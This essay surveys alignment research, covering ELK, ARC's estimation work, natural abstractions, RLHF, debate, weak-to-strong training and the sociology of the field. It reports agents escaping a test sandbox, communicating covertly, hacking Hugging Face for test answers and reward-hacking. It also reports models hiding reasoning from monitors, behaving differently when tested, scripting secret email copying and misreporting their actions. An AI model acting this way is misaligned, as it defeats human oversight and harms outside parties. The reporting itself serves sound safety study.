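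ARC's best-known use of the method was on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. Developers train a second system, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using cases in which people know the answer. To break this proposal, the researchers imagine a thief who puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera. The AI's internal calculations register the theft, so a reporter that translated them would say the diamond is gone. But training could equally have produced a reporter that predicts what a person watching the screen would believe, which would say the diamond is safe. Both reporters give the same answers in training, so nothing in training favours the honest one.

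An obvious repair is to favour the simpler reporter, since predicting a human should take a lot of calculation. ARC then imagined an AI whose concepts are so unlike ours that translating them takes even more, so the simpler reporter would be the one that predicts the human. Testing a proposal against imagined cases like this takes much less work than training a model and can expose failures that no current model would show, but it finds only the failures that somebody thinks of.

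Soares judged ELK as a way to get through a sharp left turn. An ARC researcher replied that ARC had not designed it for that and hoped instead to use it to judge whether the consequences of an AI's actions would be good. The researcher added that nobody should rely on asking an AI whether it is being deceptive, because it might not know.

In his reply to Soares, Christiano said he thought researchers should try to solve the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, even though others will turn up later. He also thought they should not become too pessimistic about an approach until they can see fairly exactly where it gets stuck. He would have accepted the sharp left turn as a bottleneck if people had examined many plausible approaches, seen them fail, and then introduced the idea to explain what those failures had in common, but he did not yet see that pattern.

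Wentworth objected that this assumes stating the problem concretely is not itself the hard part. If it is, people who work only on clearly stated problems will never reach it. Christiano explained that by "concrete" he meant that researchers should be able to give examples of the difficulty, show how it defeats particular proposals, and change their minds if it doesn't appear where they expected. He did not mean that the problem had to be mathematically formal. Wentworth wrote that he basically accepted this.

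That seems a fair standard for anyone who claims to know the hard part, and Soares partly met it by reviewing other people's plans one at a time. But he checked whether each plan addressed a problem he already believed in, while Christiano wanted to start from the failures.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

ARC hoped to solve ELK with heuristic arguments, which are explanations of a network's behaviour that are less strict than proofs and can be revised when someone points out something they missed. That goal was hard to pin down, and in 2025 ARC replaced it with a narrower one, which is to predict a neural network's average behaviour more accurately than someone could by running the network on random inputs. ARC wrote in *Competing with sampling* that it made the change because the new goal is more concrete and more closely connected to useful applications. Eric Neyman of ARC wrote in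 *ARC progress update matching sampling* (2025) that the change had brought the fastest conceptual and theoretical progress he had seen since he first worked there in 2022.

Random testing is a poor way to find rare disasters. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this with a combination lock that opens on only one combination. If there are a million combinations and a tester tries 1,000 at random, the lock usually stays shut, and the tester concludes that it never opens. About once in a thousand attempts, the tester finds the right combination and estimates that the lock opens 0.1 per cent of the time, which is a thousand times too high. By the usual measure, average squared error, guessing zero without any testing does about a thousand times better. But that guess is useless if the lock stands for a catastrophe, because it assumes the catastrophe can't happen.

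ARC wants estimates that come from the network's internal workings and never assume that untested cases resemble tested ones. An ARC researcher explains the difference with an example from arithmetic in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Take all the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion. Score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, so that 10 = 2 × 5 scores +1 and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 scores −1. The task is to estimate the average score. Suppose that somebody checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Someone who treats them as a sample would estimate

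40 / 1,000 = 0.04.

ARC's method starts from a guess of zero, because there is no obvious reason for even or odd to be more common. It treats each score as information about that one number and nothing else, which gives

40 / 1,073,741,824 ≈ 0.00000004.

The true average is very close to zero, so the second estimate is much better.

The starting guess would be badly wrong if, for example, nearly every number above 500 million had an even number of prime factors. ARC believes that such a pattern always has a reason, and that anyone who found it could add it to the estimate as advice. Good behavior by an AI in tests and bad behavior elsewhere would be another such pattern. The researchers hope to find the reason in the network's structure, without having to catch the AI behaving badly.

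The main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which each layer of numbers determines the next. The researchers know how the inputs vary, so they can calculate the average, spread and finer statistics of the first layer's values. They use these to calculate the same statistics for the second layer, and so on to the output, without running the network. For wide networks, this is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computing, both in theory and in experiments.

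ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls its result an early step. The networks it studies have random weights, so they have not learned any dangerous behaviour. ARC has made some progress with trained two-layer networks, but language models are vastly larger and get most of their behaviour from training.

If everything worked, ARC would watch a model during training, record each structure as it formed, use these records to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate was low enough. ARC would have to watch the training because the finished network could be unreadable, just as most cryptographers think a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code except what it does.

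The researcher who described this plan, speaking only for himself, says that ARC doesn't fully understand a single interesting example of how to find structure and turn it into advice, and that continued failure here would be a very serious warning sign. ARC also once hoped to detect when a model does well for the wrong reasons, which would help against both deception and cheating. He can't begin to explain how that would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. The team has spent even less time on what behaviour to aim for.

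The red flag is close to a kill criterion, though he sets no date for it.

### Concepts that two minds must share

Soares had an imaginary researcher, "John", admit that he was mostly trying to describe human values. Wentworth, the character's real counterpart, corrected this, saying that he was spending most of his time on how minds represent abstractions and how those representations match structures in the world. He wanted claims that he could test on many existing systems, and theorems showing that those claims would hold for new kinds of system. He said this looked like a much more ambitious version of interpretability.

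The best example of what Wentworth has produced is his work with David Lorell on natural latents. If someone flips a bent coin 1,000 times, the flips depend on a hidden quantity, the coin's chance of landing heads. Once someone knows that chance, the first 500 flips don't help them predict the last 500. The chance is also easy to recover from part of the data, since either half of the flips gives it to within a few percentage points. Wentworth and Lorell call a hidden quantity natural if it has both properties, at least approximately.

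They proved that if two minds make the same predictions about the flips, and each explains them with a hidden quantity that has both properties, the two quantities must contain nearly the same information. An alien might have no word for the coin's bias, but something in its thinking would correspond to that bias. This gives people who want to aim an AI at a human concept a reason to hope that the AI has the concept too.

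The theorem doesn't show which human concepts behave like the coin's bias. Temperature probably does. It is much less clear that fairness does, or that researchers could find the matching quantity inside a network that represents it in a scattered way. Wentworth has published an update to his plan nearly every year since 2021. The first put clearing up basic confusions about agency ahead of teaching an AI human values, and the 2025 update still favours theory. He has some theorems, but he has not yet shown that developers can use them to steer a language model.

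### Benson-Tilsen's advice

Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, spent about a decade trying to solve the hard problem. In November 2025, posting as tsvibt, he published advice for people who want to do the same, and began by saying he didn't especially think they should. He thinks stopping research on more powerful AI matters more, and that finding ways to increase human intelligence is a better use of resources. Unlike Soares, he thinks alignment is probably harder than anything humanity has ever done.

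His main advice to those who go ahead is similar to ARC's method. They should invent complete proposals for a safe and useful AI and then break them, five or ten times as often as they otherwise would. He prefers complete proposals because someone working on one component can easily assume that another component will solve the hard part. When a proposal fails, he wants people to generalize boldly, for example by claiming that no proposal can work without some particular feature, and then to look for arguments against the claim.

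He also warns them that the most important problems are the hardest to explain, so they attract less funding and fewer jobs, mentors and collaborators. He would rather people decide against working on the hard part for these reasons than take a loosely related job and persuade themselves that they are working on it. He says that those who discuss only neat experimental or mathematical questions are searching where it is easiest to look.

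ARC chose to study random networks by reasoning back from the catastrophes it wants to predict, so its turn to them may not be a case of this. Benson-Tilsen wrote the advice in one day and said it came without evidence or justification. It is still useful testimony, because people who have spent ten years on a problem rarely advise others to do something else.

### Too hard, or too few people

The limited results could mean that the hard part is difficult to solve directly, or that hardly anyone has tried. Soares's own figures support the second explanation. A century of work by three to six people is 300 to 600 person-years, which fifty people could complete in 6 to 12 years if the work divided neatly.

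*Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* estimates that more than 500 people already work on adjusting current models' outputs, mostly inside AI companies. It estimates 1 to 10 full-time staff for ARC's type of research, 1 to 10 for natural abstractions and 3 for the mathematical theory of agents that Kosoy started. The eight theoretical programmes for which it gives estimates have between 14 and 73 people in total. These numbers are rough, because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and admit that they mostly miss work that is hard to explain. They also give no figure for agent foundations. Alex Altair, who runs a small group in that area called Dovetail, reported for *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* that it had averaged two full-time people that year.

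Very few people have worked directly on the hard part of alignment, so their failure is weak evidence that it can't be solved. In 2023, a writer who was optimistic about alignment made a similar point, arguing that all the work done on alignment by then would not have been enough to build GPT-4. He also doubted that mathematics would help, since nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments.

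But there are few researchers partly because the problem is hard. People leave a problem that offers no feedback and few jobs, including some who were very good at it. Soares and Benson-Tilsen both tried for years, and each now thinks stopping AI development is more important. ARC's progress sped up only after it chose a narrower goal, which suggests at least some of its earlier trouble came from the kind of question it was asking. More people working on the old question might not have helped much.

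New funding may help to distinguish the two explanations. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund that began with about £15 million, and ARC's work on random networks received some of it. AISI's *Learning Theory*, one of the project's lists of problems, includes predicting when training will produce deceptive systems and explaining why models that behave well in training go wrong in new situations. It also includes a problem from Kosoy's research, finding guarantees about agents that could run on real hardware, because existing theory mostly describes ideal reasoners that no computer could run. Theorists also have a conference on mathematical approaches to alignment, ILIAD, which began in 2024. In his talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC mentions having spoken there.

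ARC is the best place to look for an effect from adding researchers, because its new problems are easy to divide among people. One academic can extend the method to transformers, the networks behind language models, while another tries it on a system from physics. If many more people work on these problems and still can't deal with trained networks, a shortage of researchers will be a much less convincing explanation. This would not test MIRI's or Wentworth's questions, which are harder to give to outsiders. Soares was hoping for one idea that would solve the whole problem, and a larger group can fail to find it for a long time without showing that it doesn't exist.

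## What work on solvable subproblems has carried over

Many more people work on solvable subproblems than on the hard part, and companies use the results every day, but neither fact shows whether the results help with harder problems. Researchers usually make a subproblem solvable with a simplifying assumption, for example that a person can tell a good answer from a bad one. If the work carries over, later researchers should have reused it, and someone should eventually have made it work without the assumption.

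### Learning from human feedback

In 2017, Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, and colleagues there and at DeepMind worked on the subproblem of training an AI toward a goal that people can recognize but can't write as a formula. They showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or a video game and asked which was better. They trained a second network to predict the answers and trained the AI to score well with it. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

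Christiano never thought reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would solve alignment. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, written in early 2023, he recalled that most machine learning researchers he talked to before 2017 thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they weren't interested in its deeper difficulties. He already expected simple versions to have problems, because consequences are hard to judge and an AI might turn on people too fast for them to correct it. He wanted a working basic version so that people could start on remedies such as iterated amplification. He planned to have a prototype of amplification with language models by the end of 2018, a schedule he later called about 2.5 times too optimistic.

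Others reused the basic version of training on human feedback on a huge scale. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT followed later that year. Every major developer has since trained its chatbots on human judgements, or on AI judgements that stand in for them.

The assumption and the weakness Wentworth pointed out both remain, though. The 2017 project had already produced an example of that weakness, when a robot hand that should have grasped an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only looked as if it was grasping. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* links this example to the worry that an AI will learn to get approval "even if that means deceiving you." Developers have since given judges AI help or replaced some of them with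 AI systems, but somebody still has to know that the AI judge is right.

Christiano thought improvements to RLHF could achieve a lot before anyone had to solve the "fundamentally confusing" problems, and that they offered a good chance of aligning modestly superhuman AI. He also thought most of the effective safety work would happen once people had nearly dangerous systems and could study realistic examples of deception.

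### Whether it sped up AI more than alignment

The most serious criticism of this work is that it made AI more profitable. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in a comment on Christiano's essay that human feedback was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft that brought about $10 billion in extra investment.

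Christiano answered that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because ordinary people could easily talk to it, and that OpenAI could have got much the same effect by training it on good example conversations. Habryka disagreed, and soon had some evidence when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that insulted and threatened people. Another forum user guessed that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method. If so, that method was not good enough to sell.

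Habryka and Christiano moved closer to agreement when they compared numbers. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion was 2 to 5 per cent of it. Christiano accepted that and guessed that such an increase might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and the whole ChatGPT release by one to four. Habryka thought this money would go more directly toward general AI than most investment, and so count for three to five times as much. Multiplying one or two weeks by that gives three to ten weeks. Habryka also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

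Both men estimated by how many weeks the work had sped up AI, but neither estimated how many weeks of alignment progress it had gained. Another commenter argued that if companies would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work had no net effect, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm by speeding up AI. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that people have to weigh harms against benefits. That seems right, but it weakens his earlier defence that commercial demand made the method increasingly certain to appear. That demand reduces the blame for speeding up AI, but also the credit for helping alignment.

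### Supervising a model that knows more

Bowman and colleagues ran their first test of sandwiching in 2022, using multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects and questions about long passages that participants did not have time to read. Participants could question a chatbot that was often wrong, and they scored roughly ten percentage points higher than the chatbot alone and further above their own scores without it. The researchers didn't train a model with the participants' judgements, so they tested only part of the original proposal.

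In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which two AI debaters that had read a story argued for different answers to a question about it, and a judge who hadn't read the story chose between them. Human judges chose correctly 88 per cent of the time and AI judges 76 per cent, compared with 60 and 48 per cent without help. Software confirmed for the judges which quotations came from the story, an advantage they might not have with a superhuman AI. Researchers at Google DeepMind then tried debate on a wider range of tasks. It helped AI judges most clearly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, and gave mixed results when the debaters' only advantage was being more capable.

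In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues studied how such supervision would hold up as the gap in ability grew. They used ratings like those in chess and looked at chains of AIs in which each supervises a stronger one. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to win about ten games in eleven, they estimated that oversight would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate game. The estimates were between 9 and 14 per cent for games about spotting a liar, finding a hidden weakness in code and advising on a simulated war. These games are simplified and the numbers depend on their rules, but the results are still a reason to worry about the plan of having each model supervise a slightly smarter one.

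The newest work, such as the 2026 software experiment that adapts sandwiching, divides a large request into small choices that a non-expert can make. Companies now routinely use AI systems to review other AI systems' work. But every experiment that can be scored needs somebody who knows the right answer, and Leike's team made little progress on tasks where nobody does. Most experiments also assume a model that makes mistakes or argues for its assigned side, and don't test one that spends months working out how to fool its supervisor.

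### Weak teachers and strong students

In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, including Leike, studied how people might supervise an AI smarter than themselves. No such AI existed yet, so they used a weak AI in place of the people. A model about as capable as GPT-2 learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples, making many mistakes. GPT-4 learned the task from these labels alone. The researchers also trained a copy of GPT-4 on correct answers. As in the sandwiching example, they calculated how much of the performance gap between the weak model and this copy was closed by the GPT-4 trained on the weak model's labels.

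GPT-4 usually did better than its teacher. It already knew a lot about the tasks, so the teacher's labels mainly showed it which of its abilities to use. On language tasks with the widest gap between teacher and student, it typically closed about 25 per cent of the gap. When the researchers also rewarded it for keeping its own confident answers where the teacher disagreed, it closed nearly 80 per cent. But it usually closed only about 10 per cent when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. Learning from human feedback depends on this task, so the method worked worst where developers would most want to use it.

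Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why success might not last. GPT-4 had difficulty imitating its teacher's mistakes, but a superhuman AI might be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. ARC illustrated this problem with its two reporters. GPT-4 had also been trained on a great deal of human writing about these tasks, and no such writing will exist for abilities that no human has.

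Burns and Leike later worked at Anthropic, where they joined Jiaxin Wen and others in 2025 on a method that uses no outside labels. A model labels the examples itself, searching for labels that are consistent and that it can predict from one another. On checking mathematical answers and on questions about common misconceptions, this worked about as well as training on correct labels. An assistant trained this way also did better than one trained with human labels. The method can bring out only ideas already natural to the model, so it can't teach a model a preference peculiar to its developers.

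In 2026 Anthropic used weak-to-strong training as a test problem for AI systems acting as alignment researchers. The AI systems raised the score a great deal on small models, but their best method gave no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic used it to train a production model. Weak-to-strong researchers have shown that training doesn't always require reliable labels from people, but they still assume that the student model isn't trying to produce answers its teacher will approve of.

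### Training against covert behaviour

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for deception, reported an attempt to train hidden misbehaviour out of models. They measured "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. Their method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to consult written principles, including a commitment to take no covert actions, before it acts.

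*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that training cut the rate of covert actions about thirtyfold, from 13 to 0.4 per cent in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent in the smaller o4-mini. The researchers chose tests that differed from the training examples, which makes the improvement more impressive. A few serious failures remained.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that somebody was testing their alignment. A model misbehaved less when the researchers made it more aware of this, and more when they made it less aware. The researchers therefore couldn't rule out that the training had partly taught the models to behave well when they noticed a test.

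A rough calculation shows how much awareness would have to explain. Suppose that o3 never took covert actions when it recognized a test, and that training changed nothing except how often it did so. Since

0.4 / 13 ≈ 0.03,

the trained model would have to recognize about 97 per cent of the tests that it had previously missed. That seems like a lot, so the training probably did some good. But a model can recognize a test without writing so, and nobody can say how the benefit divides between honesty and awareness.

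This problem has since got worse. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which OpenAI published with the model in September 2026, reports that Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer, reading the longer safety document, instead stressed that Astra is much harder to monitor, can manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and is remarkably aware of tests. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* objects to drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests of everyday use. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested an early version of Astra with its cyber safeguards off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), this version carried out an attack that nobody had asked for in 29.2 per cent of simulated runs, compared with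 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

So researchers still have to assume that a model's behavior in tests, or its written reasoning, shows what it would do elsewhere. Apollo is still working on this problem. In November 2026, OpenAI gave Apollo access to some unreleased models and their training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo will assess whether the models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

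### The agents that went looking for the answers

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well an unreleased research model could break into software. The test, ExploitGym, ran in a sealed environment without many of the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products. The model's agents escaped through a server that supplied them with software packages, and used the same server to leave messages for one another. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, because they thought they might find the answers to the test there. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls this a "warning shot".

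People who favour tractable work can point out that the causes were ordinary. OpenAI identified four: the agents cheated for reward, wouldn't give up on tasks that looked impossible, communicated without permission, and adopted goals from one another. In its longer technical report, OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These were 22 per cent of the total but 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to come up:

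(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47.

OpenAI also found that training had rewarded this kind of behaviour. One agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a weakness in its environment, copied the original and received a high reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the research model. This can happen without a sudden leap in ability or a secret long-term plan. Researchers have known for a decade that AI systems will exploit a badly designed reward, and they could work on the problem with present methods.

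OpenAI also had safeguards that it wasn't using. In early experiments after the attack, the tools and instructions that come with its products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. OpenAI also wasn't running its software for monitoring agents' written reasoning on the test. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

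Anyone who expects present methods to fail can find support in the same events. OpenAI had tested the environment's isolation, had studied deception for years, and had taught its agents to cooperate only through an official tool. It now believes that this training led to the unauthorized messages, because the agents also cooperated where nobody wanted them to. The skill generalized further than the limits on it did, which is a small example of what Soares fears. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who counts the takeover of OpenAI's own computers among "significant loss of control events".

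Fixing one near-term problem may also create another. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not certain, that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read.

OpenAI was testing a research prototype under reduced safeguards and never meant to release it, so the attack doesn't show that the anti-scheming training of 2025 failed. The attack also doesn't test the sharp left turn, because a system of the kind Yudkowsky fears would not have left such a clear record. The agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, and the bad habits grew over weeks of training. Some agents declined to join in, and at least one tried to stop others from moving private data.

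This is much closer to the "mini-treachery" that Cotra expected to see first in weaker models, but OpenAI did not recognize it in time. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to agents that were sending messages and exploring the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The server broke down on 4 July, and OpenAI's repair wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day.

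According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed these signs or did not act on them. Outsiders can't easily check how OpenAI handled the warnings, because it asked METR and Redwood Research to cover only 7 to 13 July in their 91-page independent analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, including two that it rated critical but did not discover until months after they happened, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

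OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because of its test results. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor and sometimes described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorization and reporting its work to users.

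That decision shows feedback working, but it also shows why the problem is difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become better at finishing tasks instead of stopping early, which OpenAI calls avoiding "model laziness". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to keep an agent within its limits while letting it push through obstacles. Customers pay for persistence, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were too persistent. This near-term problem deserves more work, and it got worse from one version to the next even though OpenAI was trying hard to fix it.

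### Tools, skills and feedback

Cotra and others claimed several benefits for tractable work, and the four lines of research best support the claim that it produces useful tools. Learning from human feedback gave developers a way to train models on people's judgements, and they have used it ever since. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would use more reward models that assess whether an agent behaved properly, as well as whether it finished the task. These models build on the idea that Christiano and his colleagues tested with backflips. But so far each tool has mostly helped with the next problem that people can still judge, and none has been shown to work on an AI whose actions people cannot follow.

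The evidence that skills have carried over is weaker. Christiano argued that people learn to make complicated methods work by taking small steps, and that Yudkowsky dismisses some plans as impractical because he lacks this experience. Christiano has a point, since human feedback looked impractical before 2017. Yet it is hard to separate what researchers learned from the effect of larger models and bigger budgets. The incidents also cast doubt on whether practice teaches researchers to recognize a dangerous sign when it first appears, a skill the hard part would demand. OpenAI's staff had as much practice with advanced models as almost anyone, and they let the test continue.

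Feedback has corrected mistakes in this work. Weak-to-strong training looked promising until researchers tried it on human preferences, and researchers studying covert actions found the main reason to doubt their own result. But in these cases, the researchers knew the right answer or could read the model's reasoning. Feedback from the real world has been slower, and sometimes it arrived after the damage. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If that rule had been in place and had covered the alert of 27 June, staff might have stopped the agents two weeks before the attack.

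## Whether easier work brings researchers to hard problems or keeps them away

Cotra hoped that practical experiments would draw more people into alignment research. That helps with the hard part only if some of them later move on to it, and in December 2024 Wentworth argued that the field was pushing people away from it. His postmortem, *The Field of AI Alignment*, compares most of the field to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because "this is where the light is". Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on shared methods and then speed up. It had partly settled, but mostly on methods for easy problems.

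He took this conclusion as given and linked to earlier criticisms, including Soares's review of other people's plans. Answering every researcher's reasons, he said, would have taken hundreds of pages. He wanted to explain how the field had got there, and he apologized to its researchers because this meant speculating about what was going wrong in their heads.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

Wentworth's main explanation uses two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, with computer science degrees from a middling university. Both join a training programme such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, or live on a short grant. Alice works on ELK, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. After a few months she understands why it is hard, realizes correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves into the technical side of AI policy. Bob works on debate between AI systems.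 He gets some small results, so he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has helped with any problem likely to decide whether people survive, but that is much harder to judge than whether he has results.

Nobody in this story has to prefer easy problems. With invented numbers, suppose that 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and that each year half of the first group gives up but only a tenth of the second. After three years, the numbers left are

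50 × 0.5³ ≈ 6 on hard problems and 50 × 0.9³ ≈ 36 on easy ones,

so about 85 per cent of the remaining researchers work on easy problems. Wentworth accepts that the easy problems might still be the right ones. The same sorting would happen either way, so the popularity of easy work tells us very little about its value.

Wentworth thinks companies choose their theories of AI risk in a similar way. In his example, which uses names he says he picked for no particular reason, an imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to win the race to build powerful AI but also needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, whose view of the danger rules out racing, and Paul, whose view might permit it if read loosely. He adopts Paul's view, and the version that spreads through his company is more favorable to racing than anything Paul believes.

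His other explanation is about individual psychology. Carol also starts on ELK, and notices that an AI might tamper with the sensors used to check on it. In extreme cases nobody could detect the tampering, so nobody could learn from it by trial and error. She briefly wonders if people could manage without trusting the sensors at all. Wentworth says this is the first time she has thought about the real problem. She sees no way to begin, and within seconds she flinches and goes back to something easier.

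Carol comes up with her reasons afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that solving the easier version is useful progress, or that her work will help near-term AI systems, which can then solve the rest. Wentworth thinks that most often she doesn't consider the matter at all, because the people around her treat her work as useful. As evidence that people reason in the first way, he mentions a workshop where participants had to plan solutions to levels of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game with rules that players can rewrite, and get them right on the first attempt. They apparently did the same thing as Carol very reliably, but he gives no figures.

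The claim that researchers flinch from the hard problem is much harder to test than the claim about sorting. Wentworth says that anyone who flinches will always find another excuse, so a researcher who answers his objection well looks the same as one who is avoiding the problem. Cotra, Christiano and others have also given Carol's reasons, after long thought about the hard part.

Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who won't avoid the hard part because they can see how to approach it. He blames the student clubs of effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, for supplying the field with fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thinks these students don't know enough to make progress on the hard part. In his view, that takes roughly the knowledge of a physicist with a doctorate and some research experience,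 though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. He had tried training people and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He was encouraged by the physicists and other theorists at the ILIAD conference, and wanted such people to form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

### What his critics answered

A year later, in the forum LessWrong's annual vote on older posts, the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa gave Wentworth's post −4 on a scale from −9 to 9. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* singled out his review as particularly interesting. Kwa thought much of what Wentworth called streetlighting was correct prioritization by tractability. He saw most of the post as a complaint that the average researcher doesn't share Wentworth's taste for a physicist's approach to alignment. He agreed that people at AI companies have incentives to think alignment is easy,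 but pointed out that the field was growing every year, including its theoretical parts. Another reviewer found the conclusion "recruit smarter people" uninteresting.

Kwa also endorsed a reply by Leo Gao, the OpenAI researcher who defends ambitious interpretability. Gao had compared alignment with language research, and he added that most work in many fields is predictably poor, partly because of bad incentives, while a few people do good work anyway. Kwa concluded that Wentworth was holding alignment to a very high standard. Wentworth had answered Gao that the problem was which work became popular. This matters here because newcomers are most likely to meet the popular work first.

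Some of the theorists Wentworth had praised were unhappy too. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organize ILIAD, wrote a parody in which a physicist named John chooses to dismiss other people's research provocatively rather than engage with it carefully, because he can do that from his armchair. Oldenziel considers theory neglected and possibly crucial, but he thinks blanket dismissals make it harder to win people over. He also values research on sparse autoencoders and debate.

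Vanessa Kosoy, whose work is theoretical, was more sympathetic and offered a cause that Wentworth had left out. MIRI pioneered the mathematical study of agents and then more or less declared defeat, which many people took to mean that every approach of that kind was doomed. She thought MIRI's extreme pessimism also discouraged people, who might reasonably decide to assume MIRI was wrong, since they were doomed anyway if it was right. If she is correct, advocates of working on the hard part have driven some researchers away from it.

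Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone flinches. One doubted it, because researchers win respect for pointing out new difficulties such as sensor tampering. Another replied that people used to admit it openly, saying that the real problems were too hard and that they had to eat and have friends, so they would look for money to do something vaguely related to safety. These people understood their situation, so they are better examples of Alice's and Bob's incentives than of Carol's reflex.

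Two commenters in the same discussion made estimates about the field by generalizing from people they knew. One guessed that more than 90 per cent of the money given to prevent an AI catastrophe goes to people who don't seriously claim that their research would plausibly prevent one, and marked the figure as needing a citation. The other thought that about 90 per cent of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked good for the big problem, though academics and people around MATS might be different.

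Wentworth refined his account in reply. When he shows people that their research can't solve alignment, they usually agree, and then say that it is still valuable as part of a larger solution. He thinks they need to support that claim much better, because it is difficult to design one part of a machine without knowing what the other parts are, and these researchers haven't tried to find out. This is a better argument than the one about flinching, because a researcher can answer it by describing the larger solution.

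Alice's decision may also have been a mistake. One commenter thought that trial and error often fails only because people stop at the first apparent hurdle, and that nobody had shown imperfect combinations of ELK and debate couldn't work. If so, Wentworth's example of good judgement is someone who gave up too early. Another commenter had met extremely clever people who were probably good at hard problems but had not thought much about which solutions would help with superintelligent AI. Hiring physicists would not solve that, since they can find interesting but irrelevant problems as easily as anyone else.

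### Who the trainees were

Kwa accused Wentworth of getting checkable facts wrong, including the technical background of MATS trainees. The programme's published figures mostly support Kwa. *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Gil and colleagues, 2023) reports that 88 per cent of the 60 trainees had at least a bachelor's degree. Only 30 per cent were students, and another 13 per cent, or about eight people, had a doctorate. The proportion of students was higher the following winter, at 48 per cent of 63 trainees, according to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues.

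So the typical trainee was a graduate, but only eight of the 60 had a doctorate in any subject, which is still far below the level Wentworth wants. The figures also don't show how many trainees had first come in through a student club. Ryan Kidd, a co-director of the programme, would be hard to place in Wentworth's account, because he has a doctorate in physics and also spent four years organizing an effective altruism group at his university. His ideal applicant has done technical research before, preferably as a postgraduate, in a subject such as computer science, mathematics, physics or neuroscience.

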